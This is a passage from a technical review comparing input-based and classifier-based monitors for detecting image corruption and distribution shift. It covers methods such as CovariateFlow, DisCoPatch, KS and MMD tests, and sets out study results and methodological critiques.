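On the four corruptions, the combination designed for each network averaged 0.91 for ResNet-50 and 0.93 for the ViT. For a designer who doesn't know the shift in advance, these averages are a better guide to expected performance than the top row of a table.

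Most of the scores also add little computing time if the classifier is running anyway. The softmax score adds about 1% or less and the Mahalanobis scores add 17–23%, while ODIN takes about three times as long as the classifier alone.

### CovariateFlow

Viviers and colleagues tested only input monitors, so their study can't show whether reading the image works better than reading the classifier. They argue that a monitor tied to a classifier inherits that classifier's peculiarities, and that some users who need to detect a faulty sensor have no suitable classifier. Both are sensible reasons to build an input monitor.

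Their own monitor, CovariateFlow, is a normalizing flow that models the fine detail in an image given its coarse layout. It scores an image x as follows:

1. Blur x slightly with a Gaussian filter to get the coarse layout, x_L.
2. Subtract this from the image to get the fine detail, x_H = x − x_L.
3. Use the flow to compute log p(x_H | x_L). Every coupling layer receives the coarse layout as an extra input.
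4. Combine this value with the size of its gradient in the two-sided score that the same researchers used with Glow.

A row of pixels with one sharp edge illustrates what the flow can learn. The pixels are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, with 0.2 continuing to the left and 0.8 to the right. The filter replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The two middle pixels of the coarse layout are then 0.35 and 0.65, a step of 0.3, and the detail there is −0.15 and +0.15, half the size of the step.

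If the camera had already blurred the row with the same filter, the coarse step would be 0.225 and the detail only 0.0375, a sixth of the step. A flow trained on sharp photographs could detect this mismatch. Noise produces a different mismatch because it adds detail where the coarse layout is flat.

Uniform fog with a thickness of 0.5 halves both the step and the detail, so their ratio stays at a half. Each foggy edge looks like a faint edge in clear air, and the main clue left is that all the edges are faint. Making every pixel brighter by the same amount doesn't change the detail, so CovariateFlow should have trouble detecting a brightness change.

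Viviers and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C and on ImageNet200-C, which has 200 classes and 64 × 64-pixel images. The table gives the AUROC at the lowest and highest severity.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet200-C |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.51 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.89 |
| Snow | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.54 |
| Brightness | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.55 → 0.96 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
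| Defocus blur | 0.50 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.98 |

Brightness changes are hard to detect, as expected, but fog is easier to detect than expected from the ratio alone. Fog's cloud pattern may help, but CovariateFlow detects reduced contrast even better, and reduced contrast has no such pattern. A general lack of detail therefore seems to be enough for detection.

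The poor result on snow is surprising, because snow adds sharp marks that a model of fine detail ought to detect. Part of the problem is that snow tended to lower CovariateFlow's likelihood on CIFAR-10-C but raise it on ImageNet200-C. When Viviers and colleagues used the likelihood alone, the average AUROC for snow was 0.74 on the first dataset and 0.26 on the second. Reversing the score would improve detection on ImageNet200-C but worsen it on CIFAR-10-C, and the two-sided score was close to chance on both.

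Averaged over all corruptions and severities, CovariateFlow beats the other input monitors in the study:

| Monitor | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet200-C |
|---|---|---|
| CovariateFlow, two-sided score | 0.749 | 0.723 |
| Glow, two-sided score | 0.693 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 0.675 | 0.629 |
| Adversarial VAE | 0.602 | 0.401 |

A further experiment suggests that CovariateFlow does better mainly because it models how fine detail relates to the coarse layout, not because it ignores the layout. On CIFAR-10-C, a flow that received only the fine detail had an AUROC of 0.655, slightly below the 0.678 of a flow that received the whole image. The score rose to 0.749 only when the coupling layers also received the coarse layout.

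The averages also hide large differences between input monitors. The adversarial VAE, which combines reconstruction with a discriminator, averaged 0.92 for snow on CIFAR-10-C, far above CovariateFlow's 0.58. But it averaged 0.48 for fog, slightly worse than chance. No monitor in the study was best for both snow and fog, so a single result is a poor basis for judging input monitors.

CovariateFlow can be roughly compared with BROAD's results at the worst severity. Its AUROC on ImageNet200-C is 0.54 for snow and 0.55 for brightness, while the energy score of ResNet-50 in BROAD reaches 0.94 and 0.76. Both methods reach 0.98 for Gaussian noise. The gaps may be partly due to image size, which differs between the two studies, because small images contain less of the detail that CovariateFlow needs. Still, the energy score's lead of 0.4 on snow would be hard to explain if reading pixels were generally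 better for detecting changes in pixels.

CovariateFlow has only about 950,000 parameters, but it isn't especially fast. The likelihood alone takes 22.5 milliseconds per image, and the two-sided score takes about 60 milliseconds because computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the network.

### DisCoPatch

Caetano and colleagues did test both kinds of monitor on the same shift. Their input monitor, DisCoPatch, trains a discriminator on small pieces of images:

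1. Cut clean ImageNet images into random patches of 64 × 64 pixels.
2. Train a VAE to rebuild these patches and to generate new ones from random codes.
3. Train the discriminator to separate real patches from rebuilt and generated ones, while the VAE learns to fool it.
4. In use, discard the VAE, cut 64 random patches from the new image, and average the discriminator's scores for them.

The rebuilt patches usually have too little fine detail, as blurred images do. Generated patches often have the wrong amount, and Caetano and colleagues expect the discriminator to learn from them to detect excess detail, such as noise. The discriminator can therefore learn what amount of detail is normal without seeing any corrupted images. This avoids a problem with reconstruction monitors, which give a low error to images with little detail, because DisCoPatch counts too little detail as a sign of a fake.

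The competing monitors all use the activations or logits of an image classifier. The strongest is RankFeat, which removes the dominant component from a layer's activations before computing a score. Caetano and colleagues ran all the competitors on ImageNet-C themselves and averaged DisCoPatch's results over five training runs.

| Monitor | Network it reads | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoPatch | none (reads patches) | 0.972 | 10.6% |
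| RankFeat | ResNetv2-101 | 0.913 | 38.7% |
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 0.847 | 51.3% |
| SCALE | ResNet-50 | 0.833 | 54.1% |
| FDBD | ResNet-50 | 0.822 | 57.8% |
| NNGuide | ResNet-50 | 0.786 | 58.7% |
| MOODv2 | BEiTv2 | 0.705 | 73.9% |

Their definition of FPR95 doesn't name the positive class, but with either choice DisCoPatch makes this error about a quarter as often as RankFeat.

DisCoPatch's AUROC on ImageNet-C is 0.972 in the paper's results table but 0.955 in its abstract and conclusion. Either value is the highest of the methods compared, ahead of RankFeat by 0.059 or 0.042 respectively, and ahead of third-placed ASH by at least 0.108. RankFeat's result shows that a classifier's activations contain much more information about corruption than most of the other scores extract.

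### Is DisCoPatch's comparison equal?

DisCoPatch uses *batch normalization*, which might seem to give it an unfair advantage. A batch normalization layer rescales each activation x using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a group of activations:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The network learns γ and β during training. Most networks also store μ and σ during training and keep them fixed at test time, but DisCoPatch computes them from the patches it is scoring.

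All 64 patches come from one image, so in this respect it is fair to compare DisCoPatch with single-image monitors. If the patches came from many foggy images, DisCoPatch would be a batch monitor. When the program processes several images at once, a modified layer normalizes each image's patches separately, so one image can't affect another's score.

Normalizing with the image's own statistics may even make some shifts harder to detect. Suppose a layer's activations are 2, 4 and 6 on a clear image, and uniform fog halves them and adds 3, giving 4, 5 and 6. With γ = 1 and β = 0, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so normalization removes the difference between them. With fixed statistics from clear images, the foggy activations would become 0, 0.61 and 1.22, which still differ from the clear ones. Caetano and colleagues argue that real and fake patches have different batch statistics and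 that the discriminator can exploit this. That may be true of a whole network with many layers, but this example gives no reason to expect that using the image's own statistics will automatically help detect fog.

The choice of competitors is less fair. Caetano and colleagues selected monitors that had done very well at detecting new classes, but designed DisCoPatch with covariate shift in mind. Their table doesn't include the all-layer Mahalanobis score, which was the best single score for corruptions on BROAD's ViT. Its average of 0.96 there isn't directly comparable with DisCoPatch's 0.972, but is high enough that the test should have included this score.

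RankFeat's advantage over the other classifier-based monitors might also come from its network, since it is the only one that reads ResNetv2-101. NNGuide's AUROC is 0.785 with RegNet, 0.786 with ResNet-50 and 0.781 with MobileNetV2, which suggests that the network doesn't always matter much. But in BROAD, the energy score averaged 0.91 on ResNet-50 and 0.84 on the ViT, so the network may matter more for RankFeat than it does for NNGuide.

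The selection of corrupted images can matter as much as the monitor. ASH with ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.911 on BROAD's four corruptions and 0.847 in the test by Caetano and colleagues. The difference of 0.064 is slightly larger than DisCoPatch's lead over RankFeat. This makes comparisons between tables from different papers unreliable, but it doesn't cast doubt on DisCoPatch's lead, because both monitors were tested on the same images.

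A pixel-reading monitor may also detect how someone prepared the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich shrank and cropped the ImageNet photographs to 224 × 224 pixels before corrupting them, then saved them as JPEGs. Most of the original photographs are larger, so resizing everything to 256 × 256 shrinks them but enlarges and slightly softens the corrupted copies. A monitor sensitive to fine detail could then raise an alarm because of the enlargement rather than a corruption such as fog.

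A simple control would crop, save and resize clean images in the same way, without corrupting them. If DisCoPatch gave these images higher alarm scores than untouched photographs, part of its AUROC would come from the processing.

Another reason to run this control is DisCoPatch's AUROC of 0.958 on SSB-hard, a set of new classes that differ only slightly from the familiar ones. The classifier-based monitors range from 0.643 to 0.894. It is odd that a network trained without class labels, which takes only small patches as input, separates similar classes best. Caetano and colleagues explain that training on subtle fakes draws a tighter boundary around the clean images. A difference in how the datasets were prepared could produce the same result.

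Caetano and colleagues report that DisCoPatch takes up only 25 megabytes and is up to 12 times faster than MOODv2 and up to 19 times faster than NNGuide. These comparisons include the time needed to run the competitors' large networks. If a car already runs such a network to classify images, a monitor that reads it may add only a few percent to the computing time, whereas all of DisCoPatch's computation is extra.

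### Whose features?

DisCoPatch's discriminator also turns the image into learned features before scoring it. Comparing it with RankFeat therefore mixes two questions: whether a monitor should use pixels or learned features, and whether those features should come from the monitored classifier or another network. Monitors with external encoders help separate these questions because they use learned features that don't come from the monitored classifier.

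BROAD contains the figures for such a comparison, although Guille-Escuret and colleagues didn't present them this way. Their shift-detection tests measure how well a monitor separates clean images from corrupted ones, regardless of how any other network labels them. A Mahalanobis monitor that reads the ViT therefore has the same AUROC whichever classifier the car uses. The monitor is model-internal if the car classifies images with the ViT, and an input monitor if the car classifies them with ResNet-50 and runs the ViT alongside as an external encoder.

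| Corruption | ResNet-50, best of 17 scores | ResNet-50, all-layer Mahalanobis | ViT, all-layer Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.980 | 0.929 | 0.997 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Snow | 0.943 | 0.913 | 0.961 |
| Brightness | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.863 |

For a car that uses ResNet-50, the external encoder (the ViT) is better on all four corruptions, even when ResNet-50 gets a different score for each corruption, chosen with hindsight. For a car that uses the ViT, the model-internal monitor is better on the same figures, because ResNet-50 would then be the external encoder. At least in this case, the network and layers a monitor reads matter more for detecting corruption than whether they belong to the monitored classifier.

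However, a larger or more modern encoder isn't always better. The energy score computed from the ViT's logits has an AUROC of only 0.83 for snow, well below the 0.94 obtained from ResNet-50's logits. MOODv2 uses BEiTv2, a transformer trained partly by filling in hidden parts of images. Its AUROC is 0.996 on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of unfamiliar plants, but only 0.705 on ImageNet-C, where the four monitors that read ResNet-50 reach between 0.786 and 0.847. An external encoder chosen for its results on new classes could therefore be poor at detecting corruptions such as fog.

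Some monitors, such as the diffusion monitors tested by Viviers and colleagues, use both pixels and external features. One version adds more noise to the image and compares the original with its copy using only external features. Another adds less noise and also counts the pixel error. On CIFAR-10-C, the first is better at detecting fog (0.79 against 0.70) and the second is much better at detecting Gaussian noise (0.93 against 0.65). Because the versions differ in both what they compare and how much noise they add, it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

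### Which kind led

The table lists the comparisons by the question each can answer. The two rows on external encoders use the figures from BROAD, with the all-layer Mahalanobis score on the ViT and the best average score on ResNet-50.

| Comparison | Which kind led | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|
| Guille-Escuret and colleagues: 17 scores, four severe corruptions | neither; all are model-internal | Yes between the scores, but no input monitor took part |
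| Viviers and colleagues: flows, VAEs and diffusion on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet200-C | neither; all are input monitors | Yes between input monitors, but no classifier-based score took part |
| Caetano and colleagues: DisCoPatch against classifier-based monitors on ImageNet-C | input monitor, 0.972 against 0.913 for RankFeat | Partly: both score single images, but the competitors were designed for new classes and image preparation may matter |
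| Monitoring ResNet-50: its own features or the ViT's | input monitor with external encoder, 0.955 against 0.914 | Same images, but the best scores are chosen with hindsight |
| Monitoring the ViT: its own features or ResNet-50's | model-internal monitor, 0.955 against 0.914 | Same images, but the best scores are chosen with hindsight |

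## Detecting a shift from a batch of images

A batch monitor compares recent images with clean ones as follows:

1. Choose a *reduction*, which turns each image into K numbers, such as its pixel values or the classifier's softmax outputs.
2. Apply it to a set of clean reference images and to the most recent images.
3. Run a two-sample test on the two sets of numbers. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.
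4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level α, often 0.05.

The reduction determines whether a method is an input monitor or a model-internal one. The test can stay the same across reductions, so researchers can compare pixels with classifier outputs more directly than in most single-image studies. A reduction cannot add information about a shift (the data-processing inequality), but it can remove a lot of irrelevant variation that would hide the shift.

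### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

If the reduction produces one number per image, the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* can compare the two sets. Let F(z) be the share of images whose number is at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any z:

$$Z = \sup_z \left|F_{\text{reference}}(z) - F_{\text{recent}}(z)\right|$$

Suppose the highest softmax values are 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.97 for four reference images, and 0.60, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.96 for four recent ones. Half of the recent values but none of the reference values lie below z = 0.80, so the gap there is 0.5, and no other z gives a larger one. With so few images, this isn't evidence of a shift, because two samples of this size from the same distribution would have a gap of at least 0.5 at some z about 77% of the time.

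If the reduction produces K numbers, the monitor can test each one separately. But, as with summary statistics, extra tests cause extra false alarms, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would flag about 40% of clean batches. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. For n reference images and m recent ones, the gap that one of the K numbers must then exceed is approximately

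$$Z_{\text{alarm}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2K}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

With 100 images on each side and α = 0.05, this gives:

| Numbers per image | Gap needed in one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 (such as mean brightness) | 0.192 |
| 10 (softmax outputs for CIFAR-10) | 0.245 |
| 32 (a typical PCA reduction) | 0.267 |
| 3,072 (all pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.342 |

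K appears inside a logarithm, so the number of images the correction requires grows slowly with K. To detect the same gap, a test on 3,072 pixel values needs about twice as many images as a test on ten softmax values.

The larger problem is that separate tests can't combine weak evidence from many pixels. For example, the dirty lens lowers brightness by 10, and the mean brightness of clean images has a standard deviation of 40. If the values are normally distributed, a KS test on mean brightness needs about 370 images on each side to reach its alarm threshold. A single pixel varies more from image to image than the mean does. If its standard deviation is 64, the pixel tests need about 3,000 images on each side, even though the lens has darkened every pixel.

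### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) tests all K numbers together. It uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two images are after the reduction. The usual choice is

$$\kappa(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and researchers usually derive it from the median distance between the images. For reference images x and recent images y, the squared MMD is

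$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa(x,x')} + \overline{\kappa(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{\kappa(x,y)}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of different images. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group but only 0.5 between the groups, this is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the groups come from the same distribution, it should be close to zero.

To get a p-value, the program repeatedly mixes the two groups, splits them at random and recalculates the MMD. If 12 of 1,000 random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.012.

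Unlike separate KS tests, MMD can detect changes in how the numbers vary together. But it compares every pair of images, so with 1,000 images on each side it needs about two million comparisons. It also tends to lose power when there are many dimensions. If almost all pairs are about equally far apart, the kernel gives them almost equal similarities, and the three averages hardly differ. For this reason, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the choice of a test for high-dimensional data as an open problem.

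### Softmax outputs against pixels

The main early evidence against a general advantage for input monitors comes from *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which tested eight reductions on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The simulated shifts were noise, adversarial attacks, changes in the mix of classes, and combinations of rotation, translation and zoom. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in a batch.

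Five of the reductions in the table below use only the image. A random projection replaces the pixels with random weighted sums of them. The trained encoder is the first half of an autoencoder, and the untrained encoder is the same network with random weights. The softmax outputs come from a ResNet-18 classifier. The table gives the share of shifts that each combination detected at α = 0.05, so a useless test would score about 5%.

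| Reduction | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% | 28% | 55% |
| PCA | 36% | 54% | 63% | 38% | 55% |
| Random projection | 27% | 55% | 68% | 31% | 54% |
| Untrained encoder | 33% | 56% | 77% | 43% | 61% |
| Trained encoder | 38% | 55% | 69% | 38% | 59% |
| Softmax outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% | 35% | 50% |

With KS tests, the softmax outputs performed best at every batch size from 10 to 10,000. Having only ten values to test explains only part of this advantage. By the formula above, the 32 PCA values should need about 19% more images than the ten softmax values to detect the same gap, but PCA needed 500 images to detect 46% of the shifts, while the softmax outputs detected 47% with 50.

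With MMD, the untrained encoder led or tied for the lead at every sample size, and the softmax outputs did worse than with KS tests. When each kind of monitor uses its best test, the difference between them is modest. With 100 images, the best model-internal monitor detected 47% of shifts and the best input monitor detected 43%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 70% and 61%. These results are evidence against a general advantage for reading pixels, but they don't show that softmax outputs are always much better. The averages also include changes in the mix of classes, which aren't covariate shifts.

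The remaining two reductions did poorly with small batches. One keeps only the predicted label, and a chi-squared test compares how often each label occurs in the recent and reference images. It detected 22% of shifts with 100 images, less than half as many as the full softmax outputs. The other trains a new network, a *domain classifier*, to tell recent images from reference ones. If it can do this on images held back from its training, the two groups must differ. It detected 21% of shifts with 100 images but 67% with 10,000, since it needs many images to learn from.

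### Rotation and noise

Rabanser and colleagues also give separate results for each shift, using the best reduction for each test. These are the detection rates with 100 images:

| Shift | Softmax outputs, KS | Untrained encoder, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 3% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 3% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 70% |
| Slight rotation, translation and zoom | 30% | 30% |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | 67% | 40% |
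| Strong rotation, translation and zoom | 70% | 47% |
| Adversarial attack | 43% | 27% |
| Missing images of one class | 7% | 13% |

The softmax outputs did better on medium and strong rotation, translation and zoom, and the untrained encoder did slightly better on strong noise. But the two columns differ in both the reduction and the test. Averaged over all shifts, changing from KS to MMD lowers the softmax outputs' detection rate by 12 percentage points and raises the untrained encoder's by 10, so the choice of test could account for much of the gap between 67% and 40%.

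Each percentage also appears to come from only 30 runs (two datasets, three shares of affected images and five random splits). The difference between 70% and 63% would then be 21 runs against 19, which could easily be chance. The gap on medium rotation, translation and zoom is larger, at 20 runs against 12, and persists at every batch size. The untrained encoder's lead on strong noise is also consistent, and it is largest in small batches. With ten images, the encoder detected strong noise in 50% of runs, against 17% for the softmax outputs.

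Shifts that affect only some of the images are much harder to detect. If 10% of the images are foggy, the gap between the two distributions is a tenth as large as if all of them were. Detecting that gap takes about 100 times as many images, because the alarm threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. In the experiments, KS tests on the softmax outputs for 100 images detected 64% of shifts when every image was affected, but 25% when a tenth were.

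### One confidence value per image

*KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019) reduces each image to a single number, the classifier's confidence in its predicted label, so K = 1 and no Bonferroni correction is needed. Sun and Lampert calibrated the method on 50,000 clean ImageNet images, then compared each new batch with the stored distribution. With a reference set that large, a gap of only 0.051 triggers an alarm at the 1% level for a batch of 1,000 images.

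The KS test also detects confidence that is too high. Five ImageNet classifiers were more confident on photographs of bobcats, which the researchers treated as a new class, than on clean images. With batches of 1,000 images, a test for low average confidence never detected this shift, while KS(conf) detected it every time.

KS(conf) can also detect a frozen camera that keeps sending the same picture. A single-image monitor would not normally flag the picture if it is an ordinary clean image, however often it arrives. In a batch of copies, however, all the confidence values are identical, and KS(conf) detected this reliably with about 30 copies.

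Sun and Lampert report that batches of 1,000 images were enough to detect every test scenario with at most 1% false alarms. This holds for their tests with new classes and frozen images, but not for all of their simulated camera faults. For the camera faults, they looked for the smallest batch size at which KS(conf) flagged all 10,000 shifted batches. The table lists this batch size alongside the AUROC of the same confidence value on single images.

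| Change to the image | ResNet-50, AUROC for one image | ResNet-50, batch needed | NASNetAlarge, batch needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.71 | 100 | 300 |
| Blur (σ = 2) | 0.80 | 50 | 300 |
| Noise (σ = 20) | 0.59 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Over-exposure by half | 0.59 | 1,000 | over 10,000 |
| Noise (σ = 5) | 0.52 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| Left-right flip | 0.51 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

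For rotation, the confidence values had an AUROC of 0.71, which is too low for most single-image monitors, but they detected the shift every time in batches of 100. A left-right flip hardly changed the confidence values of any of the five classifiers, so larger batches didn't help detect it.

The over-exposure test also applies to fog, because it moved every pixel halfway towards white, which is the same calculation as adding uniform white fog with a thickness of 0.5. The change barely affected NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five networks, and 10,000 images weren't enough to detect it reliably. With the contrast values assumed earlier, a simple contrast monitor could detect it from a single typical image, so for this kind of fog and this classifier, reading the image would work far better than reading the confidence.

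An ordinary two-sample test can also be slow, because it compares each new batch with the whole reference set. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) calculate in advance what share of clean images should exceed certain confidence thresholds. Their monitor then only counts the images in each new batch that exceed them, and raises an alarm if there are too few. They report better detection overall than KS tests on softmax outputs, with about 100,000 times less computation.

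### Outputs or activations

Model-internal batch monitors can also read activations, which sometimes contain evidence that the outputs lack. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested this on mammograms from six scanners in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. With 250 exams of four images each, KS tests on the softmax outputs detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners. MMD on learned features detected at least 80%, whether the features came from the classifier or from a separately trained network. As in BROAD, whether the features belonged to the monitored classifier was not the most important factor.

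This comparison also changes both the test and the reduction, but MMD alone can't explain the improvement, because it did worse with features from a network with random weights. That seems to conflict with the untrained encoder's success in the earlier study, but random features may be good enough to detect strong noise on a tiny photograph and not a scanner's subtler effect on a mammogram. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that the outputs were better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, so they recommend running both tests and correcting for the extra p-value.

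### Window size and current tools

A larger batch makes detection more reliable but delays the alarm. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) examined this trade-off for drones in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on one set of aerial photographs and tested them on the same classes in two other sets. On one of the new sets, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%.

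The researchers gave the classifier's penultimate activations to two software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally improved detection, by an amount that depended on the test. With ResNet-18, Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test already had a high detection rate with 16 images. This test is related to the KS test but uses the whole gap between two distributions, not just the maximum. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which also measures the difference between two distributions, needed larger windows.

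With a Bonferroni correction, KS tests on small windows can detect only large shifts. For ResNet-18's 512 penultimate activations, with α = 0.05 and a very large reference set, detecting a shift from 16 images requires a gap of about 0.56 between the window's and the reference set's cumulative distributions for at least one activation. With 64 images, the required gap is about 0.28.

Six single-image monitors from a third library, PyTorch-OOD, had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 on the same shift and took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image. Almansour and Tonguz conclude that batch methods detect shifts better but respond more slowly. Their timings for batch methods leave out the wait for enough images, which is 6.4 seconds for a window of 64 at ten frames a second. The detection rate also counts only shifted windows, so a test that flagged every window would score 100%. All the monitors read the classifier,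 so the results don't show whether reading pixels would have worked better.

### Repeated tests and single images

A deployed batch monitor runs its test repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, note that the chance of no false alarm in w independent tests is (1 − α)^w, where α is the false-alarm rate of each test. With α = 0.05, the chance of no false alarm in 100 clean batches is 0.6%. A camera taking ten frames a second fills 360 batches of 100 images in an hour, and testing them at this rate would produce about 18 false alarms if all were clean.

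Ackerman and colleagues instead use a *change-point model*. After each batch, the model compares the data before and after every earlier point at which the shift could have begun. The alarm threshold accounts for this repeated testing, so engineers can choose the average number of observations between false alarms. The model also estimates when the shift began.

Video causes another problem because these tests assume the images are independent. A hundred consecutive frames may show the same street, and will differ from a varied reference set even if nothing is wrong with the camera or the weather. Sun and Lampert note that the standard KS thresholds aren't valid for such sequences. Spacing the images further apart would help, but it would also delay the alarm.

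Tests on large batches can also detect differences too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's own training and test sets differ significantly, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly more to the right. Their tests also detected a change of viewing angle in COIL-100, a set of object photographs, though the change didn't harm the classifier.

A batch alarm doesn't identify which images to reject. Rabanser and colleagues tried to find the responsible images by checking which ones raised the p-value most when removed, but the results were unremarkable. A domain classifier can rank images by how typical they are of the new conditions, which helps an engineer see what has changed. But a car that must accept or reject each frame as it arrives still needs a monitor that scores single images.

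## Why the two kinds of monitor respond to different shifts

Neither kind of monitor has won every comparison so far, yet there is a common argument that input monitors ought to be better at detecting corruption:

1. Corruption changes the statistics of the pixels directly.
2. Training teaches a classifier to discard whatever doesn't help it choose a label.
3. The classifier's late layers therefore contain less evidence of corruption than the image does.
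4. Input monitors are therefore better at detecting corruption.

Viviers and colleagues make a version of this argument. They argue that encoders act as low-pass filters, which keep an image's coarse structure and lose fine detail such as noise. The first step is nearly always true, but a monitor can detect the shift only if it measures a statistic that changes. Rotating a square image by 90 degrees, for example, doesn't change its brightness or contrast. The other three steps are less certain.

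### What a classifier can lose

Suppose clean images follow a distribution P and shifted images follow Q. A monitor that checks single images flags some set A of possible images. It catches a share Q(A) of the shifted images and falsely flags a share P(A) of the clean ones. The largest difference that any monitor could achieve between these shares is the *total variation distance*:

$$TV(P,Q)=\max_A\,|Q(A)-P(A)|$$

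Now let f be the classifier up to some layer, and let P_f and Q_f be the distributions of the activations f(x) for clean and shifted images. The *data-processing inequality* states that

$$TV(P_f,Q_f)\le TV(P,Q)$$

A rule that flags certain activations also flags the images that produce them, so a monitor that reads the image could flag the same images as any monitor that reads the activations. The same reasoning applies between layers, because each layer's activations determine those of the next. The best possible monitor of a late layer therefore can't outperform the best possible monitor of an early one.

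A classifier can discard all the information that a monitor needs to detect a shift. Suppose an image has only two features, a shape score s and a haze score h. For stop signs, s averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, in both clear weather and fog. In clear weather h averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and fog raises its average to 2. A monitor that flags images with h above 1 flags 84% of foggy images and 16% of clear ones, and its AUROC is 0.92. But if the classifier computes its logit as z = 3s, the logits have the same distribution in fog as in clear weather, so any monitor that reads only z has an AUROC of 0.5.

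A more realistic classifier gives haze a little weight, with z = 3s + 0.1h. Fog now raises the logit by 0.2, but the logits of clean stop signs have a standard deviation of about 0.61, mostly because the signs vary in shape. The AUROC is about 0.59. The logit still contains evidence of fog, but variation in shape hides most of it. If every stop sign had exactly the same shape score, h could be calculated exactly from z.

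### What training removes

The usual training loss penalises a classifier for wrong labels, but not for keeping information about haze in a hidden layer. A classifier trained on both bright and dim scenes can learn to ignore brightness within that range, but if none of the training images contains fog, training doesn't directly constrain how the classifier responds to fog. This is a problem for the argument, because monitors are supposed to detect the shifts that the training images didn't cover.

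Results from untrained networks also count against the idea that training mainly removes evidence of corruption. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) ran common model-internal monitors on five copies of ResNet-50 with random weights. The monitors rated severely blurred images as unusual but noisy ones as more normal than clean ones. In the BROAD benchmark by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, a Mahalanobis monitor that read the last layer of a trained ResNet-50 detected severe noise with an AUROC of 0.96. Training can't have added information about the noise, but it seems to have changed the features so that noisy images are far from clean ones, as a distance monitor requires.

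*Data augmentation* could have the opposite effect. Engineers add altered copies of the training images, such as blurred or rotated ones, with the same labels. In the toy example, adding random haze to the training images would push the weight of h towards zero. The effect on real classifiers is less predictable. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) tested augmentations one at a time and found that none always improved accuracy under new shifts. Inverting the colours, for example, improved accuracy on two datasets of simple shapes but reduced it on three others, including one of wildlife photographs.

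Training can also encourage invariance directly. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) did this for detectors that should flag abnormal images but not normal ones taken in new conditions. On tissue images from several hospitals, two of the detectors trained this way worked almost as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. This suggests that training can make features respond less to a change of hospital, which would leave less evidence for a monitor meant to detect that change, though the study didn't test such a monitor.

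Mariani, Klomp and colleagues ran the closest experiment on monitors in *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). They trained a ResNet-34 repeatedly, changing one part of the training each time, and tested two monitors on images from other datasets. Random erasing, which replaces a rectangle of each training image with random values, raised the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC on house numbers from 0.966 to 0.987 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it lowered the same monitor's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 0.753 to 0.628. MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, made the classifier more accurate but the softmax monitor worse.

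Augmentation therefore affects what a monitor can detect, but not always in the direction the argument predicts. Mariani and colleagues also trained a classifier on blurred images, but they didn't test whether its monitors had become worse at detecting blur. The most direct test of the second step would be to train the same classifier with and without fog, snow or rotation and compare how well one monitor detects that shift, but no one seems to have published such an experiment.

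### Evidence by layer

*Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) derives an approximation for how a corruption travels through a network. If g⁰ is the change in the pixels and gˡ is the resulting change in the activations of layer l, then

$$g^{l}\approx J^{l}\,W^{l}\,g^{l-1}$$

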